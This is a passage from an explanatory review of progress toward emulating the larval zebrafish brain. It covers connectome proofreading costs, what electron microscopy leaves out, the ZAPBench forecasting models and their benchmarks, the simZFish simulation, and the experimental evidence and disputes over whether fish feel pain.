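| Fish1.5 (part of the brain) | 7 dpf | 15,017 cells | Open to outside proofreaders |
| Fish Fire&Wire | 6 dpf | A majority of neurons | Proofreading under way |

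In the conference poster *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain*, Chen (2026) confirms that the team has matched activity to wiring for a majority of the neurons, though it may be a slim one, since the ZAPBench recording covers only 51 percent of the 140,000 neurons. Chen recalls that Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. A larval zebrafish brain has less than a tenth of that volume, but it is a complete brain.

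Janelia says the project has produced the first whole-brain connectome of a vertebrate. On the same web page, it says that the work "is not yet complete" and that annotators are still proofreading it, an effort of about 35 proofreader-years. Janelia announced a relatively complete draft for the end of July, but the page does not show whether that draft appeared. Laboratories can already request access to numbered snapshots, which the team will replace as it corrects errors.

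Whether the claim to be first holds depends on what counts as a connectome. If a draft is enough, Fish1 could also claim to be first. Zanichelli and colleagues set a stricter standard for a minimal brain emulation, requiring a complete connectome with verified synaptic connections. No larval zebrafish dataset has met that standard. Laboratories that receive the data must agree not to submit papers or preprints on it before 1 December 2027, so outsiders cannot publish an assessment until then.

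Early results have nevertheless appeared at conferences. *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra-regions in the whole brain vertebrate connectome*, a 2026 Harvard poster on a fish called Fish 2.03, reports loops within the hindbrain circuits that control movement. It also reports two-way connections between the pallium and a cluster of neurons deeper in the forebrain, which might be the fish's version of the loops between the thalamus and cortex in mammals. Fish 2.03 is probably the laboratory name for the *Fish Fire&Wire* larva, since the descriptions match. The poster's abstract gives too little detail to judge how much of either loop people have proofread.

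### How much work and money a map takes

Petkova and colleagues needed between 10 minutes and an hour to proofread a cell, judging by the 1,500 or so they corrected. For 116,000 neurons, that comes to:

116,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 19,300 hours ≈ 10 person-years

116,000 × 1 hour = 116,000 hours = 58 person-years

Both lines assume a working year of 2,000 hours. For 140,000 neurons, the range is 12 to 70 person-years. Janelia's figure of 35 proofreader-years, or half an hour per neuron, falls in the middle. Twenty people could do that much work in less than two years.

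These figures could be too low, because the 1,500 cells belonged to circuits the team had chosen to study, and neurons in more tangled or damaged tissue may take longer. The figures could also be too high, because the software keeps improving. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest methods have cut important error rates by a factor of ten or more.

They also estimate the full cost of reconstructing a neuron, including preparation, imaging and proofreading. It was about $16,500 for the original map of the roundworm and is roughly $100 in recent larval zebrafish projects. At $100 each, 140,000 neurons would cost $14 million, compared with $2.3 billion at the worm's price. The $100 figure rests on experts' estimates for projects that nobody has finished, so the final cost could well be higher. Proofreading is probably not the largest part of it. If we assume a proofreader costs $80,000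 a year, 35 years of proofreading would cost $2.8 million, a fifth of the total.

Researchers have already mapped a brain of this size, the fruit fly's. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presented the map that Google, Janelia and their partners had made of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. According to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, the work took about four years, with people repeatedly checking the software's output. The fly has about ten times as many connections as the software found synapses in Fish1, though the counts are not strictly comparable because one fly synapse often contacts several cells. Several of the same people and institutions are working on the fish, and they will very likely complete the larva's map, although it may take longer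 than they hope.

### What the images leave out

Even a perfect map would not be enough to run a model, because electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but reveal very little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts and when a neuron fires.

Suppose a neuron receives ten synapses from an excitatory cell and five from an inhibitory one. If all the synapses are equally strong, excitation outweighs inhibition by ten to five when both cells fire. If each inhibitory synapse is three times as strong, inhibition outweighs excitation by 15 to ten. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. Larger synapses are often stronger, so researchers can estimate strength from size, but only roughly.

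The images don't show which receptors the receiving cell has either, and some transmitters excite one neuron and inhibit another depending on the receptor. The images also don't show the ion channels, the pores in the membrane that determine whether a neuron fires steadily, fires in bursts or stays silent until it receives a strong input. A modeller has to take these properties from other experiments or adjust them until the model matches a recording, and many different settings may produce a match.

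Chemical modulators are mostly missing too. The labels in Fish1 cover only glutamate and GABA. When Petkova and colleagues traced a serotonin neuron, the network classified its synapses as a mixture of excitatory and inhibitory. This supports the team's decision to put axons with mixed results in a separate group, but that group combines several transmitters with different effects. Neuropeptides can also drift to cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them, so no wiring diagram can show which cells they reach.

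Expansion microscopy may fill some of these gaps. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells with water and pulls its molecules apart evenly, so an ordinary light microscope can show details that were previously too small to see. They can also label particular proteins, including receptors. Zanichelli and colleagues cite methods that expand whole larvae up to five days old. In zebrafish, researchers have so far used the technique on particular synapses and groups of cells.

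### One fish at one moment

Nobody yet knows how much the wiring varies from one zebrafish to another. In roundworms, which are known for being alike, Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between animals of the same age. The wiring may well vary more between individual vertebrates.

Some parts of the larva's brain do follow a common plan. Hildebrand and colleagues compared 22 left-right pairs of large neurons that send axons to the spinal cord. Software correctly matched 21 of the pairs using only the shape and position of the axons. The team could not tell whether the connections were equally symmetrical, and comparing two sides of one fish does not show how similar the wiring is between fish.

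Petkova and colleagues ran into the same problem. They found a difference between the left and right sides in the hindbrain neurons that receive signals about water flow. This difference would make the larva more sensitive to water circling its body anticlockwise. It could be a feature of all zebrafish or a quirk of this one. Finding out would take several more maps, which would cost perhaps $14 million each if they covered the whole brain.

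Age adds to the difficulty, since Zanichelli and colleagues note that a larva's brain can change substantially within a few hours. In Fish1, the cluster of neurons that serves the flow sensors along the body had about 75 mature neurons on each side and about 50 immature ones that had barely begun to form connections. An emulation based on that map would leave the immature neurons permanently unconnected unless it also modelled how the brain grows.

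## Models of the fish brain that run, and how far they are from an emulation

Researchers have built running models of the larval zebrafish brain in three ways. Activity forecasters learn from past recordings to predict what the neurons will do next, and need no wiring diagram. Circuit models start from the connections in one small part of the brain. Embodied models join a simplified circuit to a simulated body that swims. Forecasters cover by far the most neurons, but they have the weakest claim to be emulations, because a forecast can be right without reproducing any of the causes of the activity.

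### The forecasting task

For ZAPBench, Lueckmann and colleagues filmed 71,721 neurons and challenged other researchers to predict the activity of each one. A model receives either 4 scans of past activity (3.7 seconds) or 256 scans (almost four minutes), and must predict the next 32 (about 29 seconds). It may also use the neurons' positions and a description of the visual scene, including what the fish is about to see.

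For eight of the nine conditions, the team used 70 percent of the data for training, 10 percent for choosing between versions of a model and 20 percent for the final test. They kept the ninth condition, taxis, out of training to test how a model performs on an unfamiliar stimulus.

The score is the mean absolute error (MAE):

MAE = average over all neurons of |predicted ΔF/F − recorded ΔF/F|

If three neurons have recorded values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and a model predicts 0.1, 0.3 and 0, the absolute errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, and their mean, the MAE, is 0.1. A lower MAE is better. The team calculates it separately for each of the 32 steps.

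Small errors can be easier to achieve than they look. If a neuron stayed at zero in 95 percent of scans and jumped to 0.5 in the rest, a model that always predicted zero would miss every jump but have an average error of only 0.025. The charts of results in the ZAPBench paper run from 0.015 to 0.035, so this error would fall in the middle of their range.

The team therefore supplies two naive baselines that need no training, and a model that cannot beat both has learned little of use. The mean baseline predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The stimulus baseline predicts each neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus.

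Nobody knows the best possible score. Even a perfect model of the fish would make some errors, because neural activity depends partly on chance, such as whether a synapse releases its transmitter, and partly on smells, sounds and chemical states that the microscope does not record.

### Forecasts from traces and from video

The team tested four kinds of model on the activity traces. The simplest applied the same linear formula to every neuron to predict its future activity from its past activity. Time-Mix replaced the formula with a small neural network but still treated each neuron separately. TiDE could add information about the stimulus and each neuron's position, and TSMixer could use the traces of other neurons when predicting each neuron's activity.

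Most of these models beat the naive baselines on average, but not in every setting. When the models had four scans of context and had to predict 32 steps, or about half a minute, only 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus baseline, which assumes that a neuron will repeat its earlier response to the same stimulus. That baseline did especially well when the scene flashed, turned or rotated in a regular cycle.

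With almost four minutes of context, the linear model forecast neural activity less accurately than the other models, which were nearly level. Time-Mix did as well as the rest even though it forecasts each neuron's activity without using data from any other neuron. TSMixer, which could use data from the whole brain, had no clear advantage, and TiDE did best when it wasn't given the neurons' positions. A good ZAPBench score is therefore very weak evidence that a model has captured a circuit.

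In *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video*, Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this by training a model on the video itself instead of the traces. Traces average the brightness within each cell, which discards the cell's size, the pattern of light inside it and everything between cells. The team used the cell outlines only to calculate the score. Their network, a U-Net, shrinks the image in stages so that distant parts of the brain enter the same calculation, then enlarges the result to the original size. It has 18 million adjustable weights, and most training runs used 16 data-centre graphics processors.

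Given four scans of past activity, the U-Net made the best forecasts, and its advantage was largest when predicting the next scan. Given 256 scans, it improved on the trace models only in particular cases. One likely reason is that a few seconds of a neuron's own past contain little information, so its neighbours' activity helps, while four minutes already contain most of what the neighbours would add. The team describes the U-Net as the only model on the benchmark that consistently benefits from information about more than one neuron.

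Immer and colleagues first trained the network on recordings of other larvae, with about ten times as much data, but this did not improve its forecasts for the ZAPBench fish. This may be because the brains differ too much for the extra recordings to be useful, or because the network fails to pick up what the brains have in common.

The U-Net also doesn't run forward through time as a brain does. Its user specifies how many scans ahead to predict, and the network produces that scan directly, without calculating the scans in between. Nobody could therefore silence a neuron at the fifth second of a forecast and follow the effects to the tenth. The team chose this design because forecasts that advanced one frame at a time were worse. This is sensible for forecasting, but an emulation has to reproduce the intermediate steps.

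On the unfamiliar taxis condition, the U-Net kept its advantage only when predicting the next scan. TiDE did badly because it relied on descriptions of the stimulus, and the descriptions for taxis did not resemble those in its training data. Errors also tended to be higher in the pallium, which probably plays a part in the fish's learning and memory. The pallium may be harder to predict, or the higher errors may reflect greater activity, since more active regions produce larger absolute errors.

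### Google's code search

People designed all the models described so far. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues at Google handed the design work to a language model. Their system needs a description of the task, the data and a way to score the result. The language model writes a program, and the system runs it and records its score. The system then chooses one of the existing programs, asks the language model to improve it, and scores the new version. It chooses the program with the highest value of:

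rank + c × (1/N) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this program)

Here rank runs from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, N is the number of programs so far, and c sets how much the search explores. A program gains visits when the system modifies it or any of its descendants. The first term favours good programs, and the second favours those with few visits. Because the system keeps every version, it can return to an old one when a line of improvements stalls. Scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

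The researchers also supplied ideas from the literature for predicting zebrafish activity, and they report "expert-level performance" on ZAPBench, which is a claim about forecasting. Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving predictive software from scientific discovery, which they say requires reasoning about causes. Their search optimizes whatever score it is given, so if a program can lower its MAE by exploiting the regular timing of the stimuli, the search does not favor a program for containing the right circuit.

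### The Sparse Brain Model

At the California Institute of Technology, Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues built the Sparse Brain Model, which forecasts activity across the brain. In *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025), they propose trying out experiments on the model before doing them on live fish. They tested it on a larva whose data they had not used in training. In this respect the test is harder than ZAPBench, which draws its training and test data from one animal.

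The model works on estimated spikes. Software infers each neuron's firing rate from its calcium trace, and the team converts that rate into the probability of a spike at each time point, with three time points a second. The model then alternates between two operations for each neuron. The first uses the current activity of other neurons, which the model sorts into clusters of a few hundred to save computing time, and the second uses the neuron's own past. The team calls the first operation a "dynamic connectome layer", but it contains no synapses, and its weights come entirely from activity.

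The headline result is a mean absolute error below 0.02 for the next time point. Whether that is good depends on how quiet the brain was. Spike probabilities are never negative, so a model that predicted permanent silence in every neuron would score:

MAE = average of |0 − spike probability| = average spike probability

If the average spike probability was 0.02, always predicting silence would have scored 0.02. If spikes occur at random at a given rate, as the team assumed, a probability of 0.02 in a third of a second corresponds to one spike every 16 or 17 seconds. The paper reports neither the average nor the score for predicting silence, so its headline figure could reflect real predictive skill or very little.

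Other results show that the model does not just predict silence. The average activity it predicts for each neuron closely matches the real average, and its predicted brain states cover roughly the same range as the real ones. But a forecast that every neuron will repeat what it did a third of a second ago would pass both tests almost perfectly, because its predicted states would be the real states one step late. Calcium signals change slowly, so this forecast can be hard to beat over such a short interval. Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues do not compare their model with it.

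A smaller problem is that the team kept whichever version of the model did best in validation, and the only validation fish they describe is the one that supplied the published results. They say they did not use this fish to train the model or tune its settings, but choosing the best version this way could still have inflated the score a little.

A second network predicts the fish's behaviour from four time points of brain activity. Its predictions correlate with the real behaviour at 0.42 on average, so they account for about 18 percent of the variation (0.42 squared). The team then searched for patterns of neural activity that would make this network produce unusual behaviours, and found many. The paper reports no experiment in which a living larva received one of these patterns, so nobody knows whether a fish would produce the "novel behaviors" the network predicts.

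### Why recordings alone cannot fix the wiring

A modeller would struggle to calculate from a two-hour recording how strongly each neuron influences every other. Among 70,000 neurons there are about 4.9 billion directed pairs (70,000 × 69,999), because A's influence on B can differ from B's influence on A. At one scan a second, the recording provides 7,200 values per neuron, or about 0.5 billion in all, so there are nearly ten unknown strengths for every measurement.

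The same problem appears in a single neuron. In the simplest possible model, a neuron's next value is a weighted sum of what all the neurons are doing now:

next value of neuron i = w₁ × neuron 1 + w₂ × neuron 2 + … + w₇₀,₀₀₀ × neuron 70,000

Each scan adds one equation like this. The modeller has about 7,200 equations for 70,000 unknown weights, and infinitely many sets of weights satisfy them all.

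At one scan a second, it would take more than 19 hours of filming to get as many equations as unknowns. Even that would not be enough, because the equations are not independent. Calcium signals change so slowly that each scan nearly repeats the last, and the activity of many neurons rises and falls together.

Suppose neurons A and B are always active at the same time, with a value of 1, and that neuron C then also reaches 1. Here are three sets of weights that fit:

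| Weight from A to C | Weight from B to C | C when A and B are active | C when an experimenter silences A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 (inhibited) |

All three models predict the recording perfectly, but they predict different results from an intervention. A longer recording cannot distinguish them unless A and B are sometimes active separately. A modeller can narrow the options by assuming that most weights are zero or that all of them are small, but the choice of model then depends on that assumption.

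A wiring diagram provides evidence for reducing the number of unknown weights. Fish1 has a little over 200 genuine synapses per neuron. Even if every one came from a different partner, a neuron would have some 200 unknown weights instead of 70,000, and 7,200 equations to determine them. This makes a hopeless calculation possible in principle, but it would still be difficult because the neurons missing from the recording also send signals. The individual weights of partners that always fire together would also remain ambiguous.

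### Circuit models and the control of the eyes

Modellers have already used wiring to constrain models of one small circuit, which holds a larva's eyes in position after they move. The command to move the eyes is brief, but neurons in the hindbrain turn it into lasting activity, a process known as oculomotor integration. Zanichelli and colleagues list a reconstruction of the brainstem that Vishwanathan and colleagues published in 2024. They also report that proof-of-concept simulations constrained by wiring have accurately predicted the dynamics of oculomotor integration.

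Modellers usually describe such a circuit with a rate equation:

τ dr/dt = −r + Wr + input

The symbol r stands for the list of firing rates, one per neuron. The term −r makes each neuron's activity fade over a time τ without input. The table W holds the strength of every connection, so Wr is the input the neurons receive from one another. To fill in W from a wiring diagram, a modeller can count the synapses from one neuron to another and divide by all the synapses the second neuron receives. If 6 of a neuron's 60 incoming synapses come from one partner, the entry is 0.1 if that partner is excitatory and −0.1 if it is inhibitory. The modeller then multiplies the whole table by a scale factor.

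A single group of neurons that excites itself shows how this produces a memory. If the group feeds back a fraction w of its own activity, the activity fades over a time τ / (1 − w). With τ set at 0.1 seconds for illustration:

| Feedback w | Time for activity to fade to 37 percent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 s |
| 0.9 | 1 s |
| 0.99 | 10 s |
| 1.01 | Never: activity grows |

With no feedback, the eyes would drift back almost at once, and with feedback of 0.99 they would hold their position for seconds. Raising the feedback by two percent, from 0.99 to 1.01, makes the activity run away. No current wiring diagram is that accurate, so the modeller has to adjust the scale factor until activity lasts as long as it does in the fish. The wiring can still predict the pattern of activity, such as which neurons stay active together and which ones drive the eye muscles. A successful model is therefore stronger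 evidence for the wiring than for the exact connection strengths.

Rate models also leave out spikes by design. A value of 20 means that a neuron fires 20 times a second, but the model doesn't represent when each spike occurs. On the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use to grade brain models, firing-rate units are one step below point neurons, the minimum for an emulation. A rate model of the entire larva would fall short of that minimum even if its wiring were perfect.

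### simZFish, a fish with a body

In 2025, Liu and colleagues released simZFish, an open-source simulation of a larva that sees, decides and swims. It reproduces the optomotor response, the reflex that makes a larva turn and swim along with a moving scene. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) describes in detail how simZFish works.

The simulated body is 4 mm long and slightly less dense than water. It consists of seven rigid blocks and a tail fin. The first block is the head, which has pectoral fins. Hinges with simulated motors join the blocks. Software calculates buoyancy and drag, with settings that match measurements of real larvae. Two cameras on the sides of the head serve as eyes and capture images of stripes drifting across a simulated dish.

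Signals then pass through the following stages:

1. **Retina.** Simulated cells detect changes in brightness, and four types of direction-selective cell respond to movement in one of four directions.
2. **Early pretectum.** Eight units, four on each side of the brain, receive signals from the opposite eye and keep a fading trace of them. The pretectum is a visual area in front of the optic tectum.
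3. **Late pretectum.** Twenty-four units combine the two eyes. One type, for example, responds when the scene moves outwards on both sides and prefers forward motion.
4. **Command neurons.** Two units in the midbrain control how hard the fish swims, and two in the hindbrain control turns.
5. **Spinal cord.** Twelve linked oscillators produce the rhythm of the tail, and twelve motor neurons bend the body.

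Most units in the brain add up their weighted inputs, subtract a threshold, and squeeze the result to a value between 0 and 1. The early pretectum also has a memory. At rest, each update keeps 99 percent of the old value and adds 1 percent of the new input. During a swim, it keeps 99.8 percent and adds 0.2 percent, so it responds five times more slowly. The slower response filters out most of the apparent motion that the fish causes by beating its tail.

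Larvae swim in separate bursts, and simZFish imitates this with a counter. At each update the counter rises by 0.6 times the combined activity of the two midbrain command units, plus random noise. When it passes 436, the fish swims and the counter resets. If both units are at 0.5, the counter rises by about 0.6 per update, so at one update per millisecond the fish would swim after roughly 0.7 seconds. The choice of direction is also partly random. With the hindbrain units at 0.6 on the left and 0.1 on the right, the published weights give a 59 percent chance of swimming forward, 33 percent of turning left and 8 percent of turning right.

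simZFish responds to moving stripes with a mixture of swims and turns like that of real larvae. The proposed circuit is therefore sufficient for this reflex, the optomotor response, though a different circuit might also produce it. Liu and colleagues based the circuit on anatomy and recordings, but they did not copy it from one animal's synapses, and each unit stands for a type of neuron rather than a single cell. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski call simZFish an "emulation" of the optomotor response. That is defensible for one reflex at the level of cell types, if the circuit is right, but simZFish models only a tiny fragment of the brain.

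### What the Google team recovered from simZFish

The simplicity of simZFish makes it a useful test case. Nobody knows the true circuit behind the ZAPBench recording, so researchers can rank their models against one another but cannot check whether any has found the real mechanism. In simZFish they know every connection, so the Google team could try to recover the circuit from its activity without using that knowledge, then compare the result with the actual circuit.

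The team recorded 36 units, from the early pretectum to the command neurons, 1,000 times a second for a total of 400 seconds. The simulated fish watched four patterns of motion: outward on both sides, inward on both sides, and two mixtures. The team trained models on three of the patterns and tested them on all four. The models had to predict the next 256 milliseconds of activity.

The first experiment used the true circuit as a forecaster. When the team supplied the visual input, the circuit's forecasts had almost no error. When they withheld it, the circuit did worse than a naive forecast that nothing would change. Activity in the circuit dies away without visual input, while in the recording the moving stripes kept it going. A contest that gives models only past activity could therefore rank a correct model of the brain below a trivial one. In ZAPBench, researchers can add descriptions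 of the visual scene, but not of smells, sounds or touch.

Next, the team used the language-model search from Aygün and colleagues to write up to 500 programs that predicted the activity. They ran it once without information about the circuit and once with hints about its structure. These were the best programs from each search:

| Measure (lower is better) | Without structural hints | With structural hints |
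|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, familiar motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Forecast error, new motion | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Error in the influence of units on one another | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Error in how activity fades, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Error in how activity fades, while swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

On familiar motion both programs were almost perfect, and the one without hints beat standard forecasting models by nearly a factor of ten. On the new pattern, that program's error rose more than two-thousandfold, to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. It barely used the connections from the early to the late pretectum, relying instead on connections within the late pretectum that don't exist in simZFish, and it produced oscillations that the real circuit lacks. The instructions had warned the language model to expect unfamiliar patterns and to look for causal rules, but the warning had little effect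 because the search scored programs only on familiar patterns.

The best program recovered most of the mechanism when the team gave it a table of which early units connect to which late ones, without the strengths or signs of those connections. It worked out which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory, and got their relative strengths about right. This is encouraging for models of the fish, because recording neural activity in the same animal might supply the strengths and signs that electron microscopy misses.

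The table somewhat exaggerates how much hints about structure helped, because the best program without hints generalized unusually badly. Its error on new motion was 17 times the median for the top 50 programs in that search. By median, programs with hints were still 28 times more accurate on new motion and 22 times closer to the true pattern of influence than programs without them.

It is less clear that a wiring diagram alone would help as much. Besides a map of connections, the hints included which visual signal drives each early unit, which groups depend on their own past, and the fact that swimming acts as a switch on the early units. A connectome might reveal the first and some of the second, but an electron-microscope image would probably not show a switch that changes how fast neurons respond. The study reports no search given only the map.

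The simulated recording was also far better than any real one, with no noise, missing neurons or blur from calcium imaging. It provided 400,000 time points for 36 units, or about 11,000 per unit. ZAPBench provides 7,879 time points for 71,721 neurons, or about one for every nine neurons. The team acknowledges that it chose ideal conditions and leaves noisy, incomplete data to later work. Recovering a 36-unit circuit under these conditions shows that the method can work, but is still far from recovering a whole brain.

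Based on these results, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski recommend three changes to contests like ZAPBench. Each would bring forecasting closer to emulation. Researchers should use the wiring diagram to identify sensory neurons, supply those neurons' activity to the model, and score it on how well it predicts activity in the rest of the brain. They should rank models mainly on new stimuli or on experiments that disturb the brain. They should also build the known wiring into the model from the start.

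### Scores against the minimum for an emulation

The table applies the five conditions for a minimal brain emulation to the models above.

| Model | Nearly all neurons | Accurate connectome | Diverse cell types | Point neurons or better | Timescale of spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZAPBench trace models | No: 51–72% | No | No | No | No: 0.9 s steps |
| Video model (Immer and colleagues) | No: 51–72% | No | No | No | No: 0.9 s steps |
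| Sparse Brain Model | Unclear, but much of the brain | No | No | No | No: 0.33 s steps |
| Rate models of the eye circuit | No: one circuit | Only for that circuit | Excitatory and inhibitory | No | No |
| simZFish | No: 36 central units | No: built by hand | Partly, by function | No | Partly: millisecond steps but few spikes |

The percentages in the first two rows assume a total of 140,000 or 100,000 neurons. The programs that Google's code search generates for ZAPBench use the same recording, so they fail the conditions for neurons, wiring and timescale regardless of their equations. None of the models clearly meets even one condition for the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues graded models of several species on ten scales and found none that scored highly on all ten.

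The existing models in the table overlap little. The forecasting models cover much of the brain but leave out its wiring. The eye-circuit models include wiring, but only for a small part of the brain. simZFish has a body and a plausible mechanism for a single reflex.

Computing power does not limit these models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory and 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second. If a larval zebrafish neuron needed as much, 140,000 of them would take at most 4.2 gigabytes and 0.56 trillion calculations a second, which an ordinary graphics card can provide. They also report that a single graphics processor can already simulate an entire insect nervous system. The fruit fly has about as many neurons as the larva.

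Researchers still lack a finished wiring diagram, or connectome, of the fish's brain and measurements of how its neurons and synapses behave. The connectome may come fairly soon. Once the adult fly's connectome was available, researchers built whole-brain models that correctly predicted how some feeding and grooming circuits work. A team with a proofread fish connectome could build a similar model by assigning each neuron a cell type, a standard spiking rule and connection strengths based on synapse counts.

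Such a model could meet all five conditions soon after the map is finished and still predict the fish badly. A first minimal emulation might therefore be a few years away. A faithful one could take much longer, because it would need recordings and interventions to determine the properties that the images do not show, and some account of chemical modulation, learning and growth.

In February 2026, Google's researchers still described the release of the ZAPBench fish's connectome as "upcoming". Because of the embargo on papers about early versions, a team could run a whole-brain model of the larva for some time before publishing a description of it.

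## Evidence that fish feel pain, and the case against it

A faithful copy of a fish's brain is more likely to suffer if the fish itself can suffer. Most of the well-known experiments on fish pain used juvenile or adult fish, chiefly rainbow trout, goldfish and zebrafish. They leave little doubt that fish detect injuries and respond to them. Walters (2018), in *Defining pain and painful sentience in animals*, treats this as uncontroversial for every group of animals researchers have tested. People disagree about whether an injury also feels bad to the fish.

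Nobody can measure the feeling of pain directly, so researchers usually measure aversion, or whether an animal avoids places or actions it associates with harm. But Walters notes that itch and illness can also cause aversion.

### What researchers look for

In *Defining and assessing animal pain*, Sneddon, Elwood and colleagues (2014) drew up a widely cited checklist of 17 criteria for animal pain and credited fish with 16 of them. They reasoned that an animal in pain should respond differently to harmful and harmless events, protect itself and learn to avoid the harm. Its motivation should also change, so that it later makes different decisions, such as giving something up to get a painkiller. The table groups the criteria and shows whether a reflex, a fixed response that needs no learning or choice, could meet them.

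| What researchers look for | Did fish meet it in 2014? | Could a reflex meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors, nerve pathways to the brain and processing of the signals there | Yes | Yes, these show only that the animal detects harm |
| Changes in physiology and in normal behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Moving away, protecting the body, rubbing or guarding an injury, and giving it priority over other stimuli | Yes | Mostly; rats without a forebrain do much of this |
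| Receptors for painkillers, and responses that painkillers reduce | Yes | Yes, the drug may block the signal before it reaches the brain |
| Changed choices, such as avoiding a place | Yes | No, but simple learning is enough |
| Taking painkillers, or paying a cost to get them | Yes, on thin evidence | No, but the drug may be rewarding in itself |
| Learning that a cue signals relief | No | No, but simple learning may be enough |
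| Paying a cost to avoid harm, and trading this off against other needs | Yes | No, but a simple circuit could weigh the two |

The entry about rats comes from Rose, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2014), in *Can fish really feel pain?*, the fullest statement of the sceptical case. They describe rats with all of the brain above the midbrain removed. The rats still struggled against a feeding tube and pushed at it with their forepaws. When injected, they cried out, tried to bite the syringe and licked the spot, as intact rats do. Mammals in this condition and fish without a forebrain can also learn to avoid a harmful stimulus.

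Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery apply the same reasoning more widely in a 2022 article, whose abstract Grilo (2026) reproduces in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* They call a measure a red herring if it also appears in cases where hardly anyone expects feeling, such as a spinal cord cut off from the brain or a person who is unaware of the stimulus. Withdrawal, simple learning and responses that weaken under painkillers are all red herrings by this standard.

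Trade-offs between food and harm are harder to explain as reflexes. Suppose a goldfish gets food only in a corner where it also gets electric shocks. If leaving were a pure reflex, the fish would leave at the same shock strength whether it was hungry or full. If it tolerates stronger shocks when hungry, the response isn't a pure reflex, and its brain must be combining signals about hunger and harm. But this doesn't show that the fish feels pain, because a circuit needs only two signals and a threshold to combine them, and a few units like those that steer simZFish could weigh hunger against shocks.

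The number of criteria an animal group meets is also a poor measure of how likely it is to feel pain. A group gets credit for a criterion if a single species has met it. On the 2014 list, mammals met all 17, birds and fish 16, decapods (crabs and their relatives) 14, octopuses and their relatives 12, amphibians and reptiles nine, and insects eight. Lizards probably scored lower than crabs because fewer people had tested them, rather than because they are much less likely to feel pain. Insects may have scored low for the same reason, and they had already met the one criterion that fish had not, learning that a cue signals relief.

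### Acid and venom in trout

In *Do fishes have nociceptors?*, Sneddon, Braithwaite and Gentle (2003) looked for the nerve endings that would carry any pain signal in rainbow trout. They recorded electrical activity from the trigeminal nerves, which serve the face, and found polymodal nociceptors, receptors that respond to several kinds of harm, such as strong pressure, heat and acid.

*Nociception in fish* (2007), a later study from Sneddon's laboratory, classified 121 receptors recorded in 39 trout. Of these, 17 were polymodal nociceptors, 22 were nociceptors for pressure and heat, 18 responded to pressure and chemicals, and 64 were ordinary pressure receptors. The team also tried to make the receptors more sensitive with heat and chemicals, as happens in injured mammalian skin, but the receptors either returned to normal or were permanently damaged. This may mean that injuries do not stay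 sore in trout as they do in mammals, although the recordings covered only the head.

Fish nociceptors can fire at about 0.1 grams of force, which a person would feel as a light touch, according to *Pain management in zebrafish* (Sneddon, Schroeder and colleagues, 2023), a report by a working group of FELASA, the European federation of laboratory animal science associations. The group infers that handling may hurt fish. One could as easily infer that a firing nociceptor is a poor sign of pain in fish, since otherwise they would hurt whenever they brushed against something.

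*Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, a review, describes how the 2003 study also tested behaviour. The team injected acetic acid or bee venom, which both hurt people, into the lips of some trout, injected others with salt water, and only handled the rest. Trout in all four groups breathed faster and stopped eating, so handling alone had some effect. But the acid and venom groups breathed faster than the controls and for longer, and they took longer to start eating again. They also rocked from side to side on their fins while resting on the gravel, and the acid group rubbed their lips against the gravel and the tank wall. Their general swimming and use of a shelter did not change.

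The control groups are the best feature of this experiment, because stress from handling and the prick of the needle cannot explain the difference between acid and salt water. The lip-rubbing is especially suggestive because the fish directed it at the injured spot. But James Rose, a neuroscientist at the University of Wyoming, denied in *A critique of the paper* that the study offers any legitimate evidence of pain in trout. He later led the sceptical review that described rats without a forebrain licking their injection sites. If an animal can tend an injury without a forebrain, then rubbing is weak evidence that the animal feels anything. This argument weakens the claim that rubbing proves pain, but it doesn't show that the trout felt nothing.

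### A disputed replication

In 2008 Newby and Stevens tried to reproduce the effect in trout by injecting 2 and 5 percent acetic acid under the skin. The fish breathed faster, as in the earlier work, but they swam normally, went back to feeding without delay and didn't rub themselves.

*The effects of the acetic acid "pain" test on feeding* (Sneddon, 2009) answered that the acid was too strong. Recordings in Sneddon's laboratory had shown that 2 percent acid applied to the skin stops nociceptors from signalling and in effect kills them. A fish whose nociceptors no longer work would have nothing to react to. She also objected that Newby and Stevens had not followed the published protocol. This is fair, since their study tested a similar idea but was not a strict replication.

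Sneddon's explanation does not fit the zebrafish results well, however. Reilly and colleagues, whose work she lists among her own laboratory's, found that 5 percent acid makes zebrafish less active. Other teams have seen a larger effect at 10 percent than at 5 percent. If 2 percent acid silences nociceptors, stronger acid should not produce stronger responses. Perhaps zebrafish nociceptors withstand acid better than those of trout, or acid injected into a lip spreads and stimulates healthy nerve endings at the edges. But acid under a trout's skin would spread too. The faster breathing in Newby and Stevens' trout also needs an explanation, though acid entering the blood could cause it without any nociceptor signal.

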